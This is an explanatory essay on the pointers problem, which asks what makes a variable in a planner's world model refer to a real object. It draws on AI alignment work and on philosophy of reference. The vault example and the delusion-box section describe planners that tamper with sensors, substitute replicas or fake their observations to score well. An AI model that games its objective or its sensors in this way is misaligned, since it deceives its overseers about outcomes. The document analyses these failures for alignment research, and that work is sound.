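# The Pointers Problem: What Makes a Variable in a Planner's World Model Refer to a Real Object

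## Planners, world models and what a variable stands for

The pointers problem concerns machines that plan with a model of the world. Such a machine can pursue a goal about something inside its model, for example a variable that seems to stand for a diamond or a person. The problem is to say what in the real world that variable corresponds to, if anything, and to make the real thing the goal. Philosophers have long asked the same question about words and thoughts. It matters in AI safety because a planner acts on its model. If its "diamond" variable in fact stands for something that only resembles a diamond, the planner will pursue that instead.

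### The parts of a planner

A planner is a system that searches over possible plans and picks the one it predicts will score best on its objective. It predicts each plan's outcome using a world model, an internal representation of how the world works. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes two components that most such models share. An encoder compresses sensor data into a short list of numbers, and a dynamics model predicts how that list will change if the system takes a given action. By applying the dynamics model repeatedly, the planner can simulate a whole plan before it acts.

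An observable is a variable whose value the system reads directly from a sensor, such as a camera image. A latent variable is one that the model infers from observables. Whether a diamond is in a vault is a latent variable, because the model has to infer it from the camera's pixels. John Wentworth (2020) points out in *The Pointers Problem* that people also have to infer the things they care about, such as trees, cars and other people, because their eyes deliver photon counts.

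The latent variables of a learned model have no built-in labels. Zidan and colleagues describe an influential system by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber that compressed each frame of 64 by 64 pixels into 32 numbers. Training adjusts such numbers until they are useful for prediction and control, but it does not require that each object a person would recognize have its own number. DeepMind's program MuZero reached superhuman play in Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without ever reconstructing the board or the screen from its internal state. Calling one of a model's variables "diamond" is therefore a hypothesis about what the variable represents, and it can be wrong even when the model predicts very well.

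The objective takes the form of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, higher for better. A plan can usually lead to several outcomes, so the planner needs an average. The expected utility of a plan is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the plan leads to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the theory's slogan as choosing the act with the highest expected utility. For a planner the rule is

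$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{z} P_M(z \mid \pi)\, U(z)$$

Here π ranges over the available plans and z over the outcomes that the model M can represent. P_M(z | π) is the probability that M assigns to outcome z if the planner carries out plan π, and U(z) is the utility of z. Many working planners use a similar rule. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), the planner encodes a goal, predicts the latent state in which each plan would end, computes a cost from that state, and chooses the plan with the lowest cost.

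Every term in the sum belongs to the model. The diamond itself does not occur in it.

### A vault with three plans

Suppose a vault holds a diamond on a pedestal, a camera watches the pedestal, and thieves may try to steal the diamond. The planner can post a guard, loop an old recording into the camera feed, or place a glass replica on the pedestal. The diamond stays in the vault with probability 0.90 if the planner posts a guard, and 0.50 under either of the other plans. Glass and diamond look the same on camera. Suppose also that the planner's world model has all these probabilities exactly right.

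| Plan | Camera shows a diamond | Diamond is in the vault | Hard, shiny object is on the pedestal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post a guard | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Loop an old recording | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Place a glass replica | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Let the utility be 1 if the variable in the objective is true and 0 if it is false. The expected utility of a plan is then p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the planner simply takes the largest number in the relevant column. (Nothing hangs on the choice of 1 and 0. Multiplying all utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, never changes which plan comes out on top.)

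If the objective depends on the camera image, the guard scores 0.90, the replica 0.99 and the recording 1.00. The planner therefore loops the recording, and there is a 50% chance that the diamond is gone. This is sensor tampering, which means making the sensors show a good outcome that has not happened.

The obvious repair is to define the objective over the model's latent variable that represents the diamond, instead of over the image. If that variable tracks the diamond, posting the guard scores 0.90 and the other two plans score 0.50 each, so the planner posts the guard.

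But suppose the designers have the wrong variable. They found one that was on in every training scene with a diamond and off in every scene without one, and they labelled it "diamond". In fact it tracks whether a hard, shiny object is on the pedestal, and in training every such object was a diamond. Now the guard scores 0.90, the recording 0.50 and the replica 0.99, so the planner puts the glass replica on the pedestal, and the real diamond's chance of survival is again 0.50.

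Looping the recording is now the worst plan instead of the best, because the model correctly predicts that a doctored camera feed does not affect the pedestal. Designers who tested only for camera tampering would see their repair succeed. The mistake is in what the variable stands for, and a more accurate world model would not have helped, since no prediction in the table is false.

### From sensor to variable, and from variable to world

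The planner can exploit two gaps between the camera and the diamond. Looping the recording exploits the gap between the sensor and the latent variable, while placing the replica exploits the gap between the latent variable and the world. An objective defined inside the model closes only the first gap.

*Environmental goals*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes the gap between an agent's sensors and its environment. In its example, designers want an apricot on a plate, and the system receives a video feed and a reward from a person who presses a button on seeing an apricot. While the system's range of action is narrow, it can get the reward only by supplying an apricot. With a wider range, it could make fake apricots, seize the button, or put a screen in front of the camera. The reward and the apricot always occur together during training, so the training data can't show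 which of the two the system has learned to pursue. The aim is an agent whose goal is a latent variable in the environment, and which would therefore use any new powers to supply apricots more effectively. Here "latent variable" means the state of the plate itself. A planner has only its own model's variable for the plate, which leaves the problem of whether that variable matches the plate's actual state.

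Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, describes that remaining gap in his 2016 article *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. In his example, one person puts objects on a pedestal and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry. The labelled examples fit the concept "strawberry", but they also fit "object from a strawberry farm", "object that makes the labeller think of a strawberry" and "whatever gets the button pressed". If the labeller once slips and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, only the last of these concepts accounts for the label. For a learner that understands the labeller well enough, that unintended concept therefore fits the data best. Letting the learner ask for more labels does not help if it can make a plastic strawberry that fools her, because she will press the button and the wrong concept will gain support. Yudkowsky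 did not think the problem hopeless. He suggested, among other things, capping the complexity of the concept once the system has learned it well enough, so that it cannot come to include a model of the labeller.

### Goodhart's law and the price of a small error

A museum guide who confused "hard, shiny object on the pedestal" with "diamond" might work a whole career without trouble, because the two nearly always go together. A planner with the same confusion goes wrong quickly, because it searches for plans that score well, and those include plans that put some other hard, shiny object on the pedestal instead of a diamond.

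This is an instance of Goodhart's law: optimizing a stand-in for a goal makes the two diverge. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation about monetary policy, and the popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) discusses two varieties that also occur in the vault. In causal Goodhart, the score rises with a feature that is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. For example, longer answers may tend to be better, but padding an answer does not improve it. Similarly, a shiny pedestal does not produce a diamond. In adversarial Goodhart, the system manipulates the score itself, as the planner does with the recording.

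How badly a measure diverges from its goal depends on the errors. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the discrepancy, and study what happens to G as one selects for ever higher M. If G and ξ both follow a normal distribution and G varies more than ξ, G keeps rising with M. They call this case benign, even though the correlation between M and G among the top scorers shrinks to zero. For example, if the errors are independent of the goal and the goal's variance is three times theirs, the goal accounts for about three quarters of a high score.

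The result changes when ξ has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but not vanishingly so, while G does not. An extreme score then most likely comes from an extreme error. If the errors are independent of the goal, the expected value of G stops short of its maximum however hard one optimizes. In an example where large errors tend to come with low values of G, the expected value of G falls to its minimum. The replica looks more like this last example than the benign one, since the shiny-object variable is wrong exactly when the diamond is missing.

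In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) show that further planning can make a plan worse even as its predicted cost falls. They tested released world models with a standard planner that samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples again around those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. After every round, they executed the current plan. In a task where an agent must get through a door into another room, the plan succeeded on 56% of problems after 11 rounds but only 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. After 60 rounds, success was down to 28%. They compare this to optimizing an image until a classifier labels it a cat with near certainty, which can produce a mosaic of coloured blocks. The failure came from a flaw in the training data that made the model predict only half the distance each action actually moved the agent.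 After they fine-tuned the model on corrected data, the same planner succeeded on 82% of problems.

The effect is not universal. Of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner in the study, seven ended up failing between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, and the other six failed at most 8%. These are also errors of prediction, not reference, because the goal was right but the model mispredicted how to reach it. The same mechanism also applies to errors of reference, but the remedy may not. When the planner limited each search to 10 rounds, observed where it had ended up and planned again, it solved 88% of the door problems. Observing again does not correct a planner that has just put glass on the pedestal, because its "diamond" variable is still on and gives it no reason to replan.

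*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, imperfect objective over outcomes does worse than an agent that knows nothing about the world or the goal. The paper considers a world in which nearly every possible outcome is worth far less to the designers than the present state. For example, a robot controlled by a random, untrained network would fall over and lie there, while a superintelligent robot with a random objective would rearrange the world to satisfy it. It is debatable how well real objectives meet the paper's conditions. The paper also shows that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

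It is hard to know how much to optimize. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. That is too pessimistic for the door task, where Tian and colleagues chose a stopping round on a separate set of problems and it did as well as the best round in hindsight. They could do this because they used a simulator to check whether the agent had really reached its goal. The owner of the vault has no such check, only a camera and perhaps a variable that somebody has labelled "diamond".

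An account of what makes a variable in a planner's world model refer to a real object must identify the variable's referent, the real thing it stands for, if there is one. As Wentworth notes, the human concept of a ghost probably has no referent. The account must also explain why the variable refers to the diamond and not to something that accompanied the diamond throughout training, such as a pattern of light on the lens or a shine on the pedestal. The link between variable and referent must hold when the planner considers plans that nobody foresaw, and when it replaces its model with a better one that divides the world into different kinds of thing. Someone must also be able to build or check the link using only evidence from sensors that the planner may be able to tamper with. Researchers turned this predicament into a thought experiment called SmartVault in 2021.

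## Philosophical theories of what makes a symbol refer

Philosophers have mostly asked what makes names refer, and then what makes thoughts refer. Around 1900, Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell gave the classic answer, which later writers call the description theory. On this theory, a speaker associates a description with each name, such as "the teacher of Alexander the Great" with "Aristotle", and the name refers to whoever fits the description. If nobody fits, the name has no referent.

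David Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, gives the example of a detective who attributes a list of acts to Jack the Ripper. The detective is partly guessing that one person did everything on the list, and partly stipulating that "Jack the Ripper" refers to that person, if he exists. Lewis holds that if nobody did everything on the list, the name can still refer to whoever comes closest, and that if two people come equally close, it refers to both of them indeterminately.

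Saul Kripke attacked the description theory in 1970 lectures later published as *Naming and Necessity*. Most people who have heard of the logician Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagined that a man called Schmidt had done the work and Gödel had stolen the manuscript. The description theory would then imply that these people are talking about Schmidt when they say "Gödel". Kripke thought it obvious that they are talking about Gödel and believe something false about him. People can also refer to someone without knowing a description that fits only that person. Many people know only that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist, which is true of plenty of others, but they still refer to Feynman when they use his name.

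Hilary Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and reference*, argued similarly about words for substances. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes is XYZ, a different compound from H₂O. In 1750 nobody on either planet could tell the two liquids apart. An Earthling and his double on Twin Earth would have had the same sensations and descriptions in mind, such as "clear", "drinkable" and "falls as rain". Yet the Earthling's "water" referred to H₂O and his double's to XYZ, so Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

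Lewis thought that the description theory could survive these objections if descriptions were allowed to mention causes and the speaker's surroundings. "Water" might refer to whatever stuff around here is the source of my uses of the word. But he conceded that the theory only explains how speakers who can already refer to some things come to refer to others. The detective can introduce "Jack the Ripper" because the words in his description already refer to things, and something else has to explain how those words refer.

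### Namings and chains of use

Kripke called his account a picture rather than a theory. Parents name a baby, and the name passes from speaker to speaker, each intending to use it for the same person as the speaker he learned it from. A speaker at the far end of the chain refers to the person the parents named, whatever he believes about that person. The chain explains why "Gödel" refers to Gödel and not to Schmidt, and why Earth's "water" refers to H₂O, since that is what was in the lakes when people began to use the word.

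Gareth Evans pointed out in 1973 that an unbroken chain of use can lead back to the wrong thing. "Madagascar" comes from a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors and applied the name to the island. He meant to use the name as the sailors did, and later speakers meant to use it as he did, so on Kripke's picture it should still refer to part of the mainland, but it plainly refers to the island. Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it. Nearly everything speakers now associate with "Madagascar" comes from dealings with the island, so the name refers to the island.

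The naming that starts the chain can also be ambiguous. Suppose a jeweller holds up a stone and says, "Let's call this kind of thing 'diamond'." The stone is a diamond, but it is also a crystal, a piece of carbon, a gem and a hard, shiny object, and its causal relation to the naming is the same under each description. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the causal relation doesn't settle whether the jeweller named the stone as a diamond or as a shiny object. More samples help only if they rule out some of the possible meanings. If the jeweller refuses to call a piece of glass "diamond", that rules out "shiny object", but "gem found before this afternoon" still fits every sample.

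In the 1980s, Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny concluded that the namer must have some general category in mind, such as "mineral". That is probably right about jewellers, but it reintroduces descriptions where causes were supposed to replace them, and the jeweller's idea of a mineral must itself refer to something.

### Putnam's model-theoretic argument

Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, argued that there are always many ways to match our whole vocabulary to the world so that what we say comes out true. This challenges the natural view that these links support one another and together leave only one such match, even if no single word has its referent fixed in isolation.

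Putnam starts with an ideal theory. It is complete, consistent, and as simple and elegant as possible, and it predicts every observation correctly. On the common-sense view, such a theory could still be false. Putnam assumes that the world has infinitely many parts and that the theory says so. A model of the theory is a collection of objects, together with an assignment of the theory's words to them, that makes every sentence of the theory true. By a theorem of logic, any consistent theory of this kind has a model of every infinite size. Putnam chooses a model with exactly as many objects as the world has parts, and pairs each object with one part. If each word then refers to the parts of the world paired with its referents in the model, the theory is true of the world.

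The new scheme fits every observation and makes the whole theory true. If someone objects that the words were not meant to refer to these things, Putnam asks what more "meant" could require. Adding that "cat" refers to whatever causes people to say "cat" does not help, because "causes" can be reinterpreted too. Putnam concluded that it makes no sense to suppose that an ideal theory might be false, and he gave up the kind of realism on which such a theory could be false.

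A simpler version starts with a working scheme of reference and shuffles the objects it assigns to words. Iseda (1997), in *Putnam's model theoretic argument*, traces this version to an appendix in Putnam's 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*. The argument needs only a world of three objects, such as the Sun, the Earth and the Moon. The shuffle replaces the Sun with the Earth, the Earth with the Moon, and the Moon with the Sun in everything that the words refer to.

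| Expression | Usual referent | Referent after the shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| "the Sun" | Sun | Earth |
| "the Earth" | Earth | Moon |
| "the Moon" | Moon | Sun |
| "is a star" | Sun | Earth |
| "is inhabited" | Earth | Moon |
| "is bigger than" | Sun–Earth, Sun–Moon, Earth–Moon | Earth–Moon, Earth–Sun, Moon–Sun |

"The Sun is a star" is still true, because "the Sun" now refers to the Earth and "is a star" is now true of the Earth. "The Sun is bigger than the Earth" is true because the pair Earth–Moon is on the new list for "is bigger than". "The Moon is inhabited" was false and remains false, since "the Moon" now refers to the Sun and "is inhabited" applies only to the Moon. This is no accident. If I(a) is the referent of a name a, I(F) is the set of things that a predicate F is true of, and π is the shuffle, then

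$$I(a) \in I(F) \iff \pi(I(a)) \in \pi(I(F))$$

because π never sends two objects to the same place. Sentences with "something" and "everything" keep their truth values too, since the shuffle leaves the same three objects in the world. So every sentence keeps its truth value while every expression changes its referent, and no further true sentence could tell the two schemes apart.

Lewis accepted that this refutes the view that reference is whatever makes our total theory true, but he denied that it refutes every other constraint on reference. If reference depends on causes, then a scheme of reference has to match the actual causal facts, not just make the sentence "reference depends on causes" come out true under some reinterpretation. Similarly, a minimum height for pilots limits who may fly, whatever anyone decides to mean by "height". A sceptic can keep asking how the words that state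 the constraint got their own referents, and will never lose the debate. Lewis attributed this to how debates work and thought it showed nothing about reference.

Lewis's own candidate for the constraint was the naturalness of the referents, not a causal connection. He held that some classes of things correspond to real similarities in nature and most do not. Naturalness comes in degrees. The silver things are a more natural class than the metal things, which are more natural than the green things, and far below these are classes whose members have nothing in common. Other things being equal, the correct scheme is the one with the more natural referents, but Lewis weighed naturalness against making our theory true. He noted that he could refer to an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe, although it was a very poor candidate.

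In the three-object world, the shuffle turns "is bigger than" from a real relation of size into an arbitrary list of pairs. The effect on "is a star" is harder to see because the shuffled word still applies to only one object, but with billions of objects nearly every shuffled word would stand for a jumble of unrelated things. The same preference would favour "diamond" over "gem found before this afternoon". It does much less for words such as "chair" or "gift", whose referents have little in common physically. Williams (2005), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, argues that Lewis's proposal is well motivated rather than ad hoc, but has severe limitations.

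### Information, and the two ways it goes wrong

Words plausibly get their referents from the thoughts of the people who use them, but this leaves open what makes thoughts refer. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske tried to explain this using the kind of information that smoke carries about fire or tree rings carry about a tree's age. In the weak form of this relation, as defined in Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), one thing carries information about another if its state changes the probability of the other's state. Dretske's version is much stricter. As formulated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), a state R indicates a condition C only if C holds and the probability of C given R is 1, provided that certain background conditions are met.

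Dretske's standard has trouble accounting for mistaken thoughts, a difficulty called the disjunction problem. Suppose that of every 100 times someone thinks "horse", a horse is in front of her 95 times, and the other five times it is a cow on a dark night. Given the thought, the probability of a horse is 0.95, while the probability of a horse or a cow on a dark night is 1. Dretske's standard requires a probability of 1, so the thought indicates only "horse or cow on a dark night". But then the thought was true all 100 times, and she never made a mistake. Anything else that might trigger the thought would also become part of what it indicates.

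Relaxing the standard to the strongest correlation does not help, because "A or B" is always at least as probable as A alone. Shea adds that strength is the wrong criterion. An animal may rely on a sign that only slightly raises the chance of a predator, because missing one would be fatal.

The distance problem concerns the chain of causes between a horse and a thought about it. Light reflected by the horse forms a pattern on the retina, which sets off signals in the optic nerve. The thought carries information about every link, usually more reliably about the nearer ones. Yet people think about horses and chairs, not about their retinas. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone who saw only a stream of light would not try to sit on it.

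Jerry Fodor proposed a solution to the disjunction problem in the late 1980s. Horses cause "horse" thoughts, and so do cows on dark nights, but cows do so only because they can look like horses. If horses did not cause the thought, cows would not either. But if the woman had a torch and cows no longer fooled her, horses would still make her think "horse". Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. Roughly, a symbol means X if it is a law that Xs cause it, if some Xs actually have caused it, and if anything else that causes it does so only because Xs do.

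The test handles the cow case. A pattern of light on the retina is harder, because the dependence seems to run the wrong way. A horse in plain view causes the thought only because the light does. Fodor replied that no particular pattern matters. A person can recognize a horse from the front or from behind, by its neigh, or from someone's report, and the list of such signals has no end, so no law connects any fixed set of them with the thought. This reply is plausible for people, but it fails for a creature that can detect something in only one way, because there would then be more reason to say that the creature represents the signal than the thing it detects.

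The theory also struggles with good imitations. Someone who goes by sparkle might call both diamonds and cut glass "diamond". If diamonds were dull, glass would still make her think "diamond", so the connection with glass does not depend on the connection with diamonds. On Fodor's conditions, her thought therefore does not mean "diamond". The dependence can be restored by supposing that she intends to withdraw the word whenever a jeweller tells her the stone is glass. But an intention about diamonds and glass is itself a mental state with content, and the theory was meant to explain how mental states get their content.

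### Functions, and the frog

Teleosemantics is the family of theories that explain what a representation is about in terms of functions. On the most common account, the function of a part of an organism is the effect for which natural selection favoured parts of that type. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, so functions, unlike correlations, provide a standard that a thing can fail to meet. Functions can also come from learning or, as some later writers have proposed for neural networks, from training.

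Dretske took this step in 1986, when he suggested that a representation is about whatever it has the function of indicating. He then found a problem with this proposal. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them along the Earth's magnetic field, down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them makes them swim up to their deaths. This looks like a mistake if the magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free sediment. But one can equally say that their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly. The distance problem therefore arises for functions too. Dretske answered that a creature's state is definitely about a distant thing only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect that thing. This would rule out whatever an animal perceives by innate mechanisms alone, and he later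 seems to have dropped the requirement.

Karen Neander kept Dretske's emphasis on how a representation is produced. On her theory, a perceptual state represents whatever the system has the function of responding to by producing that state. To handle the distance problem, she added a condition about means and ends. Natural selection favoured responding to light from an object as a means of responding to the object, not the reverse, so the state represents the object rather than the light.

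Ruth Millikan looked instead at how the rest of the organism uses the representation. In her theory, a producer sends a signal and a consumer acts on it. The signal represents the condition that must hold for the consumer's response to work in the way that led natural selection to preserve that response. For example, when a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when danger was near and otherwise wasted energy, so the slap means danger at that place and time. The signal need not be reliable, as long as the danger was real often enough for the habit of diving to benefit the beavers overall.

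David Papineau developed a related view for creatures with beliefs and desires. A desire represents the result it has the function of bringing about, and a belief represents, roughly, the condition that guarantees that acting on the belief will satisfy the desire. When someone goes to the fridge because he wants food, the belief he is acting on is true if there is food in the fridge.

The usual test case for these theories is what a signal in a frog's visual system represents. A frog flicks out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. In a pond most of these are flies, but in a laboratory a frog will also snap at black dots.

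Neander holds that the frog's signal refers to something small, dark and moving. The frog's eye does not respond to nutritional value, so natural selection cannot have favoured it for doing so. Millikan holds that the signal refers to frog food. The signal's consumer is the mechanism that catches prey, and its function is to feed the frog. Over the frog's evolutionary history, this mechanism fed the frog only when there was food where the signal indicated, and not merely something small, dark and moving.

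| What sets off the signal | On Neander's theory | On Millikan's theory |
|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct |
| A moving black dot | Correct | Error |
| The experimenter's hand, in a frog with brain damage | Error | Error |

Neander's verdict fits how scientists explain vision, as a process that detects surface features first. Shea objects that it does not explain the frog's failures. A frog that moves to a place full of small black things that are not flies will starve, and it is odd to say that its visual signals were correct throughout.

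Paul Pietroski devised a story as an objection to Millikan's theory. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that red things cause and that they enjoy. These kimu climb the nearest hill every morning to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so they survive and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf in that direction. Yet a modern kimu may never have met a snorf, and it will run toward a red flag planted in the middle of a snorf pack. Pietroski thinks it absurd to say that such a creature represents anything about snorf. Millikan accepts that it does, as does Shea for creatures this simple. Shea suspects that readers who disagree are picturing kimu that consciously see red.

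### How definite is the frog's signal?

Someone who accepts Millikan's theory must still decide whether a frog's signal represents "frog food", "a fly" or "a source of protein". In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga separates the question of which link in the causal chain a signal represents from the question of which property of that link it represents. His example is a set of neurons that a dragonfly uses to intercept prey. Millikan's theory answers the first question well. Light on the retina does not feed the dragonfly, so the neurons represent something further out. But if the prey is a mosquito, it is small, nutritious and not poisonous, and each of these properties helps explain why catching it benefits the dragonfly. Looking at the consumer does not tell us which of them the neurons represent.

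If the signal's content includes every condition needed for the frog to benefit, it becomes absurdly specific. A frog gained nothing from eating an infected fly, or from going after a healthy one with a crow standing beside it, so perhaps its signal means "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the frog's visual system could have the function of signalling this only if the light reaching the eye carried information about infections and crows, which it doesn't. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the signal's meaning depend partly on the system that produces it, and many readers had understood her theory to say that the system that uses the signal determines its meaning.

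Manolo Martínez suggests that the signal represents the natural kind that explains why the useful properties occur together, which for the frog would be flies. This is similar to Lewis's preference for natural referents. Shea's counterexample is a hypothetical rainforest frog that spawns in small pools, nearly all of which are inside pitcher plants, and finds them by the look and smell of the plants. The plant is the natural kind that explains all these signs, but the frog needs water, so it would not be making a mistake if it spawned in a pool in a hollow log.

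There may be no further fact to find. Daniel Dennett thought the indeterminacy in such cases was harmless, and Shea also accepts some of it. Shea sees no reason why a mechanism as simple as the frog's should distinguish flying insects from flying nutritious objects. He expects less indeterminacy where many components interact, because what each component represents then has to fit with what the others represent.

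### Swampman

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that particles in a swamp collided by chance and formed an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks out, greets Davidson's friends and seems to discuss philosophy. But nothing selected or designed any part of him, and he has not learned anything. If functions come from history, his brain has no functions. Standard forms of teleosemantics therefore imply that he has no beliefs or desires and is not thinking about anything, which many people find incredible.

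Some philosophers have responded by defining functions without reference to history. Bence Nanay, for example, holds roughly that a trait's function is to do whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's eyes would then have functions from the start. Shea objects that almost anything would contribute to fitness in some environment, and that without history there is no principled way to say which environment counts.

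Millikan and Neander maintain that thoughts require a certain history, and they reject the intuition that Swampman has thoughts. In 1700 it was natural to think that water could exist without H₂O, but this turned out to be impossible because water is H₂O. Similarly, they argue, having thoughts may turn out to consist partly in having a certain history. Papineau makes the weaker claim that teleosemantics describes what thoughts are in the actual world, where there are no swampmen, so it does not matter whether a merely possible one would think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Schulte has replied that one cannot concede that a thinking Swampman is even possible and still claim to have reduced thoughts to functions.

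Shea gives a reason why history should matter. We use what a creature represents to explain why its behaviour succeeds or fails, so something must make an outcome a success. He imagines two swamp creatures that have just come into existence. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, while Misser reliably reaches a little too far, so that the objects glance off the edge of its hand. At that moment, nothing makes catching a success and glancing a failure. If a random change then turned Catcher into a second Misser, an account based only on present dispositions would count it as succeeding at something new. On such an account, no creature with a steady habit could ever be in error.

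On Shea's account, however, the history can be short. A system has the task of producing an outcome if it can do so from a range of starting points and if evolution, learning or the system's own survival has stabilized that behaviour. An internal state represents the thing, among those it correlates with or maps, that most directly explains how the system performs the task. The account does not require a separate consumer of the representation, which is an advantage because one is hard to identify in a densely connected brain. Once Catcher has caught a few things, and has learned from feedback or sustained itself by doing so, catching becomes its task and a later tendency to miss counts as an error. Shea is more cautious about Swampman. His theory covers only simple, unconscious representations, and he leaves open the possibility that a conscious duplicate of a human would have thoughts from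 the first moment.

Some philosophers, including Michael Rescorla, think the account's conditions for being a representation are too easy to meet. The account also depends at every step on judgements about which explanation is the most direct, and the dispute over the kimu suggests that philosophers will not always agree on these judgements.

Shea also lets deliberate design take the place of selection or learning. A guided missile that reliably lands a kilometre north of its target misrepresents the target's position, because its makers built it to hit the target. This account is reasonable for missiles, but it would be circular as a theory of where meaning originally comes from, since the makers had to be able to think about the target before they could build anything to hit it.

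## Objectives computed inside a model, from the 2011 proposals to working planners

The makers of a guided missile know its target, but designers of a more general agent often have to write its objective before the agent has learned what its surroundings contain. The simplest option is to define the objective in terms of what the agent observes. In 2011, two researchers worked out what a very capable agent would do with such an objective.

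### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied variants of AIXI, an idealized agent with unlimited computing power. At every step, the agent sends an action to its environment and receives an observation. Ring and Orseau added a device called a delusion box. Part of each action is a program that the box applies to the next observation before the agent receives it. In the vault, for example, the program could replace the camera image with an old recording.

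They compared four agents that differ in what they try to achieve.

| Agent | What raises its score | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward number that arrives with each observation | Sets the number to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that pass a fixed test, the sooner the better | Produces the shortest series that passes |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a series that is easy to predict |
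| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out hypotheses about the environment | Avoids constant use of it |

Suppose that the reinforcement-learning agent's rewards lie between 0 and 1, that it would average r without using the box, and that it assigns probability p to the box existing. Using the box is worth at least p per step, because the reward is 1 if the box works. Leaving it alone is worth at most pr + (1 − p). The agent therefore uses the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. If r is 0.5, that threshold is two thirds, and the agent can raise p above it by exploring.

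The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception because it can predict the output of a program it wrote, so it learns nothing about the environment from the output. This is little help to the owner of the vault, because the agent's objective doesn't include keeping a diamond safe.

### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a remedy drawn from his own experience. His dogs were out of sight as he wrote, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cared about their happiness, which he judged from his mental model of the house rather than from what he could see at that moment.

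His agent likewise computes utility in two steps. It first finds the model that best explains its history, and then scores the states that the model infers:

$$q^* = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q), \qquad u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q^*)\,U(h, z)$$

Here h is the history of actions and observations, and q is a candidate model written as a program. The prior probability ρ(q) halves with every extra bit in the program, which favours simple models. Each z is a possible history of the chosen model's internal states, and U scores h and z together. The utility of h is the average of these scores over what may really have happened, given what the agent has done and seen.

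The simpler of Hibbard's two examples has a hidden switch that keeps its position for four time steps and then moves to a random one. A sensor shows the position, but the agent can override the sensor with any reading. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the switch's next position. During a training period, it overrides the sensor for a step or two and finds that the old reading comes back when it stops. Something other than the reading must have stored the position, so the agent's model gains a variable for the switch that is separate from the sensor.

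The agent can average 0.875 if it leaves the sensor alone, by guessing correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth. If it overrides the sensor permanently, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it has no reason to delude itself. An agent scored on the sensor reading could have averaged 1 by making the reading match its guess.

In the other example, the agent has to guess the state of something it never observes. The environment has three switches, and the two visible ones run through a seven-step cycle. Two switches have only four combinations, too few to track a position in that cycle, so the agent infers a third switch. Its utility is 1 when its guess matches "the environment variable that is not observed" in either reading. One of the switches has a 1% chance of going the wrong way at each step, so the agent has to keep watching to stay accurate.

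Hibbard explained both examples the same way. An agent that scores the state of the environment needs to know that state, and deluding itself would make its estimates worse. He noted an exception for deterministic environments, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe them. Such an agent would neither gain nor lose by using the delusion box.

The phrase that identifies the third switch refers to whatever in the learned model fits it, just as the detective's description of Jack the Ripper refers to whoever fits that description. Hibbard acknowledged that nothing might fit, or more than one thing. In a world of three switches, it is easy to write a phrase that fits only the right one. For real agents he imagined objectives such as "1 when John Smith is healthy", with texts, photographs and recordings to identify John Smith, and he assumed that some algorithm would match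 these specifications to the right structures in the model. The pointers problem is mostly about that algorithm, which could easily find the wrong match. For example, photographs of diamonds would match a variable for hard, shiny objects as well as they would match a variable for diamonds.

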